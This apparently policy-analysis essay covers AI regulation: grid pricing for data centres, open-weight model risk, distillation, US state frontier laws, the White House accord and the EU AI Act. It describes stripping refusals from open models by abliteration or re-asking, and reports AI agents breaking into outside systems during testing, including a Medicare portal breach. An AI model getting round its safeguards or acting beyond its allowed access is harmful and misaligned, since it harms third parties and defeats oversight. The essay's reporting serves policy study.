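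Data centres could also agree to lose power first when the grid runs short of electricity. PJM has proposed this for large new users that don't bring enough capacity of their own. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by Dvorkin and Silverman that connecting large users on these terms would cut the total cost of the power system by $15 billion to $16 billion a year. These terms suit training better than serving users, because a developer can pause a training run for a few hot hours but can't easily make customers wait. Households would still face higher electricity prices when supply is tight, just before PJM cuts anyone off.

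How much a developer's pledge protects other customers depends on its wording. In the example, a developer that promises to pay for its own power owes $300 a day, while one that promises to cover the increase it causes owes another $24,750. The second promise requires someone to calculate what the price would have been without the data centre, and the dispute between the monitor and Boswall and colleagues shows how much people can disagree about that figure.

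None of these charges covers carbon dioxide or smoke. A charge of $100 a tonne on carbon dioxide would add about $40 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from the gas plant described above, and it would apply wherever the developer built. Limits on smoke and other exhaust have to be local, because the harm depends on who lives downwind. They also have to apply to on-site generators, or developers will have a reason to leave the grid.

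### The ballot measures of 3 November 2026

Local voters have restricted data centres directly through ballot measures. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters supported restrictions in every vote except the one in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some of its towns banned all data centres, while others banned only those using more than 25 MW. One Kansas measure sets a ten-year ban, which voters can reverse, on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

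A local ban can keep out noise and exhaust and protect the town's water, but it does little to hold down electricity bills. PJM's last two auctions set one price for the whole region, so a data centre that moves 50 miles down the road raises bills in the town that rejected it by about as much as if it had been built there. The town also gives up the property tax. If a data centre leaves PJM for a grid with spare power plants, customers in both places may gain.

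Developers may also move to places with less power to refuse them. An organiser quoted by Mother Jones says that companies already choose marginalised and mostly Black communities. A statewide rule on pollution is therefore fairer than separate local bans, though the bans give towns bargaining power, because a developer that wants to build there now has to offer enough to win a vote.

### Who can still get power

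The harm from electricity use is the easiest of these to price. Regulators already set tariffs for large customers, and they would not have to decide how dangerous a model is or prove that it caused a particular loss. A charge would also apply equally to training and use, so no one would need to know how the developer divides its electricity between them.

Rules that demand large sums in advance threaten competition. PJM's original plan for the special auction required collateral of $1.5 million per MW, or $150 million for a 100 MW data centre. FERC questioned that requirement. A 100 MW gas plant would cost about $300 million. Amazon or Google can easily raise such sums. They can also pay turbine makers extra for early delivery, which pushes smaller buyers further back in the queue. The IEA says five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas.

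Most AI start-ups don't build data centres. They rent computing power, often from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which also sell AI models. A higher electricity price would raise a start-up's rent slightly, but a shortage of grid connections would leave it dependent on its competitors for computing power. Independent data-centre companies are the main alternative, and a rule that only the largest firms can meet would hurt these companies first.

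A separate auction can limit this problem if it sells capacity in small blocks and spreads the payments over the contract. Letting companies choose to accept interruptions to their supply also helps smaller ones, because they can connect without paying for a power plant. Rules that apply only to new users favour the largest cloud companies, which already have many connections and would keep buying at the ordinary price, while a newcomer would have to pay for a new plant at today's construction costs.

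## DeepSeek R1 and later open-weight models

A start-up that can't afford the computing power to train a model can download one that someone else trained. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to *Open-weight models*, a running series by the research institute Epoch AI. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the release briefly wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American technology companies.

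R1 alarmed investors, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable tasks. They think this changed in the summer of 2026 with two more Chinese models, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, which can do many of the programming jobs that earn Anthropic its revenue. Moonshot published the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. Amazon released Ergo, now the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December.

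Of all the forms of release, open weights do the most for small firms and leave the developer with the least control over harm.

### How far behind closed models they are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days between a closed model on sale first reaching a given score on a general index of ability and the release of the weights of an open model with the same score. R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag has not fallen steadily across all open-weight models, since Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024 and Ergo was 175.

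Other estimates of the lag range from three to eight months. The longest is from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, released in June, about level with a closed model from six months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports Mozilla's September estimate of just over four months.

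| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | General ability | just over 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
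| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

Some of the spread is due to when the gap was measured. The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so it is smallest on the day of release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December, although the model had not changed.

The comparison also depends on the test. On a public set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Developers can train on public tests or similar material, so the private result is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A four-month lag is therefore a fair summary of the published benchmarks but probably understates the lag on hard tasks.

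### Why a release is final

Since a developer can't recall published weights or block the people who use them, the only remaining safeguards are those trained into the model. These are mainly refusals, which AISI says are often easy to remove. Some people edit the weights so that the model stops refusing, a technique called abliteration, and share the altered copies on Hugging Face, a popular site for downloading models. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that abliteration doesn't make a model more capable but does make it answer questions it used to decline.

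Misusers often don't need to go that far. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software from a known flaw.

Moonshot instead tried to keep some dangerous knowledge out of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cybersecurity data from its training. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the released model solves 81% of the problems on a cybersecurity benchmark, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version. The removal doubled the failure rate but left most of the ability in place. Someone with the weights could train the missing skills back in, though that would take more data, money and expertise than removing refusals.

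The size of the largest open-weight models gives some protection against misuse for a while. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most users will therefore go through a hosting company, which can block them. But a criminal can rent servers and install a private copy. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year, so the need for expensive hardware doesn't keep any given ability out of reach for long.

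### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Suppose a criminal can break into 30 of every 100 poorly defended networks using search engines and older models, and 32 using a new open model. The marginal risk is 2 networks per 100. A regulator who counts all 32 will block models that make almost no difference.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to measure how dangerous a well-resourced misuser could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how they retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text.

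The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was available. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish.

The test's design is sound because it assumes that misusers will strip out the refusals. But OpenAI judged its own product against its own danger levels. A model weaker than o3 could still be harmful, and OpenAI can't monitor people who run the model themselves or close their accounts, as it can with o3. The test also covers only what the researchers could do in 2025, and better methods may later get more out of the same weights.

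Government evaluators have since tested Chinese models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the model's weights. The evaluators gave Kimi K3 known flaws in 41 versions of the Chrome browser's code and asked it to build attacks. It never built the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 cases on average. In the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI had used on Claude Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting it.

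By that comparison, Kimi K3 added to what open models could do, but not to what closed models could already do. However, the evaluators had switched off the closed models' outer filters, which a criminal paying for access can't do. A weaker model that never blocks users may be more useful to that criminal than a stronger one that does, so comparing raw ability can understate the marginal risk.

The baseline also rises with each release. Suppose a regulator approves any open model that adds no more than 2 break-ins per 100 networks to what earlier models allow. After ten approved releases, the criminal could break into 50 of every 100 networks instead of 30. The regulator could avoid this by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, but it might then block a model when equally dangerous ones are already free to download.

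AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That was reasonable then, but it is harder to defend for hacking now. Browser makers often publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

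The rest of the AI Frontiers argument is stronger. Banks can still block suspicious payments, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and software companies can ship updates faster. These defences also work against misuse of closed models.

### Prices and adoption

Running a model as good as GPT-4 costs about $0.40 per million tokens, down from $20 three years ago. UC Today reports that Mozilla attributes this fall largely to open-weight releases. These releases clearly contributed, since Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek forced other suppliers to cut prices within months in 2024, according to Business Standard (2026). But prices would probably have dropped a long way without them, because the IEA estimates that the energy needed for each AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year.

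The present price gap is also uncertain. A Linux Foundation analysis that Mozilla cites found that closed models cost about six times as much per call as open ones of similar quality. Digital Watch reports a smaller gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest comparable American model. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

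People use open models heavily. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, sent nearly a third of its tokens to open ones by late 2025. By June 2026 its top five models by token count were all open, although closed models still received more requests. These figures likely overstate open models' share of the whole market, because developers who use OpenRouter can switch suppliers easily and probably care more about price than large companies with contracts do. Fireworks, a hosting company, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues say is twice the traffic of OpenAI's API in March.

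Publishing a model's weights can also make business sense. Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reports that demand for Kimi K3 was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch. Because the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers that Moonshot couldn't. The licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is free for most users, but companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year must reach an agreement with Moonshot. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) describes a similar limit on reselling Ergo. These terms favour small firms, unlike most compliance costs.

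New firms can build on open models without anyone's permission. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers. A hospital or law firm can use an open model without sending its records to a supplier, and outside researchers can look for hidden faults that they could not find through a website. AISI says some of its safety research needs access to weights.

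Most of these benefits go to people who pay the developer nothing, so a regulator has to count them along with the harms.

### Training on American models' answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy (quoted in CyberScoop). Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the firms allegedly spread their requests over several routes to get round restrictions and shared bulk-bought subscriptions among teams, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

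China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. According to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American developers had themselves disclosed using it extensively on Chinese models. It also accused Washington of using its security agencies on behalf of private companies, and threatened countermeasures.

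Distillation isn't illegal, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, and it can't reproduce everything a leading model does. But Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into mainstream industry, with official encouragement. In one early example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of opening fake accounts to get such answers, which is a separate issue from distillation itself.

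Distillation reduces the leading developer's reward for its research, as Pigou said copying does to inventors. If the reward falls too far, companies may spend less on research. Distillation also affects how quickly harmful abilities spread, because open-weight rivals that learn from models on sale advance faster when a developer releases quickly and slower when it restricts a model.

Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks but was far behind in hacking and mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that distillation could explain the difference. Claude Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so rivals had little chance to copy its hacking skills. Alternatively, Moonshot may have focused on other areas. An Economist editorial, republished by Mint, predicts that chip shortages and the crackdown on distillation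 will delay a Chinese equivalent of Mythos by months, or a year at most.

### Rules for models that nobody controls

Many proposed AI rules require developers to act after release, such as by monitoring for misuse, blocking offenders or withdrawing faulty models. Applying such rules to open-weight models amounts to banning them. Making developers liable for what others do with altered copies could have much the same effect. AI Frontiers describes bills in the US Congress that would allow open release only for low-risk frontier models and would make it a crime to upload, or even download, the others. Exemptions for cheap models don't help newcomers once their models get close enough to the frontier to compete with the leaders.

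Rules that apply before publication suit open weights better than rules that apply afterward. The gpt-oss test is a workable template: testers retrain the model to make it harmful, compare it with what is already available, and publish the reasons for the release decision. Even AI Frontiers, which wants openness to be the default, would accept mandatory outside testing if it proves necessary.

A period of hosted access before the weights are published would give the testers time. Moonshot already did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, selling access for 12 days before publishing the weights. Extending that period to two or three months would let evaluators see how people misuse the model while its developer can still switch it off. The developer would still earn money from the model during that time. The delay would hurt start-ups waiting for the weights, and a company like Moonshot that can't serve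 all its customers itself.

However, the US government can't impose this on Moonshot, and gains little by imposing it on American firms alone. When Amazon published Ergo, it was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index, so blocking it would have denied misusers little. Hacking may be an exception, because Moonshot removed some of its model's training data.

The US government is also considering limits on American businesses' use of Chinese open models. Amazon says its customers worry about a ban or a requirement to disclose which models they use. A ban would do little against criminals, who could keep the copies they already have or download new ones abroad. It would mostly restrict law-abiding companies, including the many American AI firms that rely on cheap Chinese models. The Economist thinks a ban would fail even if the government could enforce it, because China's home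 market is large enough to support its developers. A ban would also reduce competition for OpenAI and Anthropic, which warned policymakers about these models in July.

A limit on business use makes more sense if the aim is to protect the users themselves. Just Security published an argument for testing and restricting Chinese models, based partly on CAISI's findings of security weaknesses and political bias towards the Chinese Communist Party. Companies would obey such a limit, and a narrow version could cover power stations or government offices without restricting start-ups.

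Keeping dangerous open models away from criminals would require an agreement between the United States and China, which publish most open models. At a July meeting in Chengdu, American officials raised distillation. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. In its September reply, the Chinese ministry said it was still willing to hold the AI talks that the two countries' leaders had agreed to.

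## Disclosure and audits in three US state laws and the White House accord

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that try to make frontier models safer without letting officials decide when developers may release them. Developers must publish safety plans and report serious accidents, and Illinois will also require audits. In September 2026 six companies made similar promises to the White House that are not backed by law. John Bailey compares the three state laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The state laws cost small firms little, but it is less clear how much they protect third parties.

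### Who has to comply

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a frontier developer as a company that trains one. Both count a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

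Most duties fall on large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risks and report serious accidents. But the fines in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the RAISE Act, apply only to large developers.

Most start-ups have no obligations under these laws because they never train a model near the threshold size. Adapting another company's large model doesn't make a start-up a frontier developer either, since the laws count the computing power the start-up itself used. The thresholds therefore exempt the firms that fixed compliance costs would burden most.

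Revenue measures what a company can afford, not how dangerous its model is. A company with $10 billion from investors and nothing yet on sale could train the best model in the world without counting as large. A company whose revenue jumped from $100 million to $5 billion in a year could do the same until the following January. The computation threshold has a similar gap, because a developer that trains efficiently or distils a stronger model may get a capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

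Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for regulating large companies instead of particular models, because limits based on computing power quickly go out of date. American regulators already take this approach in finance and insurance. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that any definition that is too broad burdens fairly harmless models, while one that is too narrow misses dangerous ones. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it told a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

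### What they have to publish and report

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it uses, how it decides on a release, how it protects its weights from theft and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It can publish the summary on the day of release, so the summary need not give anyone time to prepare, whereas Project Glasswing gave Mozilla that time.

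The company decides how strict its framework is. A state can fine it for breaking its own rules but not for writing weak ones. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the promises vague. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law like this wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

| | California | New York |
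|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Usually every three months | Usually every three months |
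| Registration | Not required | Every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. This definition excludes Grok's sexual images, Sora's fake news clips, higher electricity bills, and a break-in at a clinic by a criminal who directs the model himself. The laws therefore do very little about most of the harms that outsiders have suffered so far.

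Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law makes Illinois the only US jurisdiction that requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices (Dunne 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). The audits will be annual and start in 2028 (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

Audits address the main complaint about California's law, SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but someone still has to come forward.

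An annual audit is slow for this industry, though. The seven developers in Segreto's count released 23 flagship models in the first half of 2026. At that rate, an average developer would release six or seven between audits. A compliance audit also checks only whether the company followed its plan, not whether the plan is adequate.

### The fines in proportion

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, it took in $1 million in under eight minutes and $3 million, New York's penalty for a repeat violation, in about 23 minutes.

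A company that considered only the fine would often save money by skipping promised tests and paying it. Anthropic's revenue is about $185 million a day. If holding back a model for two more weeks of promised tests cost it 1% of revenue over those weeks, it would lose about $26 million, or 26 times the maximum fine for a first violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for the same kind of developer, which is a stronger deterrent.

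The fixed limit also places the largest relative burden on the smallest companies it covers. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, more than 100 times the share Anthropic would pay.

### Whether disclosure reduces the harm

Publishing information about a harm doesn't make anyone pay for it. If the factory in the smoke example publishes exact figures for its smoke, it still makes the product, and the neighbours still lose 7. Disclosure helps only if it leads somebody to sue, refuse to buy or charge more for insurance.

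Suppose the neighbours can sue but can rarely prove who harmed them, so the factory pays for the damage of 7 in only one case out of ten. Its expected cost rises from 6 to 6.7, still below the product's value of 10 to its buyer, so production continues. Better evidence raises the chance that the factory will have to pay, but production stops only once that chance passes about 57%, when the expected payment exceeds the gain of 4 from the sale. Disclosure can therefore help many victims win compensation without changing what the factory does.

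A court can judge a developer against its published framework, and a company that skipped its own tests would find it hard to argue that it had been careful. But New York's law gives victims no right to sue under it, although they keep any rights they have under other laws. Both states also exempt accident reports from their public-records laws, and the yearly public summaries will be anonymous and combined, so a hospital whose records leak may never find out that a model was involved.

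Large customers can refuse a model with bad test results, but they do this mainly to protect themselves. Their interests match the public's when the same fault threatens both. For example, an agent that breaks into computer systems might break into theirs. In Grok's case the interests differed, because the customers wanted the pictures. Insurers could charge riskier developers more, as Tomei and colleagues propose, but they need a record of past accidents to set prices, and the states keep the details confidential.

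The strongest argument for these laws is that they produce evidence for writing better ones. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because companies design and disclose their own safeguards, government checks their claims, and lawmakers learn what works. Ziosi also says California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This evidence is valuable if the state acts on it, but it does not help the people harmed in the meantime.

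### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control. Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether they hack into other systems;
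2. give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement.

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. Amazon, which released its Ergo model two months after the accord, did not sign it, and neither did any Chinese developer.

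The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

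Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Voluntary public promises can still have legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a court deciding whether a developer was careless could consider whether it commissioned the audit it promised.

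The accord calls for audits, whereas California's SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require an audit. The accord is weaker than SB 53 on disclosure, because nobody has to publish what the auditors find.

### How companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023, leading developers had already promised the White House, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then released.

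In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also score zero, so the scores measure openness as much as conduct. It is a problem in itself that the public can't tell whether a low score reflects poor security or poor disclosure.

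California's legislature found that major developers had already made safety frameworks common practice on their own, but that not all developers were reporting enough. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into commitments the public can evaluate and the state can enforce.

Companies seem to keep promises that require little sacrifice. Publishing a safety document takes little effort and may attract customers. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and keeping it could have meant losing the lead. The accord's promises fall in between, because companies can easily hire an auditor but may have to give up a lot to follow its recommendations.

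### Harm before any release

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

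Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

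Neither state's deadline would probably have applied to the Medicare breach. A critical safety incident, in both laws, requires one of the following:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

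Nobody reported a death or an injury from the breach, and its minor effects fell far short of $1 billion in damage. Breaking into someone else's portal is also not the same as deceiving OpenAI. The 15-day and 72-hour reporting deadlines don't matter if the event doesn't count as an incident. The EU's duty to report incidents may have the same gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the duty seems to count only physical damage to property.

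Critics argue that federal policy focuses on the wrong stage. According to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026), an order Trump signed in early June asks developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release, and leaves developers in full control of what they build. A review before release would not have prevented a breach during testing. Delaying releases could make such breaches more likely if companies kept using their most capable models internally while they waited.

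The state laws cover this stage better than the criticism suggests. They apply once a company starts training a frontier model, and they require quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use. The accord's first layer also names unintended hacking. But the summaries cover only catastrophic risk, and the accord doesn't require the company to tell the victim of a hack.

Lawmakers could fill the gap with a narrower rule. It would require a developer to tell a system's owner within 72 hours of learning that its model had accessed the system without permission, whatever the damage. The owner could then close the hole and warn anyone whose data the agent had seen, which the Australian government had no chance to do for about three months. The rule would cost a small developer almost nothing unless its models broke into systems. It would also cover widespread harm that the present definition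 excludes because it is too small to count as a catastrophe.

### Attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws since December 2025. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* describes an executive order that directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to attach conditions to states' broadband funding. By June 2026 the order had not displaced the states' approach to frontier models, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026).

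Congress could override the state laws directly. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. States would keep their general laws and could still regulate what happens once a model is deployed. The draft would put federal duties on the companies the state laws cover, those with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained a frontier model. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO trade union federation were among the groups that criticized the override.

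The split between development and deployment matters for harms like the Medicare breach because states would lose their power over the stage at which that breach happened. Outsiders would then depend on the federal duties being as good as the states'. The Institute for Law & AI describes the federal duties as similar to California's and New York's, plus independent auditors under CAISI, the federal centre that tested Kimi K3.

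Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter that favours a national rule, describes the bill's tiers. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their framework. That audit would not check whether the framework is good enough. Very large developers would also need a licensed organisation to judge that, including for models used only inside the company. A very large developer is one that has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. A company that spends that much of its investors' money but has $5 billion or less in revenue would therefore escape the strictest checks. Tam wrote in November that none of the federal proposals had become law.

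OpenAI wants Congress to copy the state laws and then override them, a plan it calls "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). OpenAI would have to change little, since it already has to comply with California's law, and the plan would protect it from stricter state laws later. Even Gavin Newsom, the governor who signed SB 53, said the law "does a little, not enough". If Congress had made California's rules the national limit in 2025, Illinois could not have added audits in 2026.

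The difficulty of following different rules in each state is a weak argument against the frontier laws, because they exempt start-ups from nearly everything and, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes, California's and New York's are now largely identical in scope. Companies' complaint is fair for state AI legislation more broadly, since legislatures were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026 and a start-up can't afford a lawyer for each state.

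A single federal rule could hurt newcomers more if it relied on too few approved assessors. The newsletter gives the example of a market with three qualified inspectors and a nine-month wait for every appointment. Tunguz estimates that a frontier model stays on top for 41 days, so a developer would lose its lead long before anyone inspected its model. The FRONTIER Act would have a federal watchdog study the supply of assessors every year, and its strictest tier would cover only developers much larger than most newcomers.

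## The EU AI Act, and what the EU's privacy law did to competition

Unlike the American state laws, the European Union's AI Act lets officials examine a frontier model themselves and have it taken off the market. The European Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, and by early December it was reportedly preparing its first formal cases, against Anthropic and OpenAI. Opponents of the Act fear that it will delay new models in Europe and leave the market to the largest firms. Some evidence on this comes from economists who measured how competition changed after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018.

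### What developers have to do

The Act calls models such as GPT and Claude general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the rule of thumb that a model counts if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations. Its developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation includes the model's energy use, but only officials can ask to see it.

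More duties apply above 10^25 operations, where the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Unlike the California and New York laws, the Act sets no minimum number of victims. The developer must try to make the model misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will.

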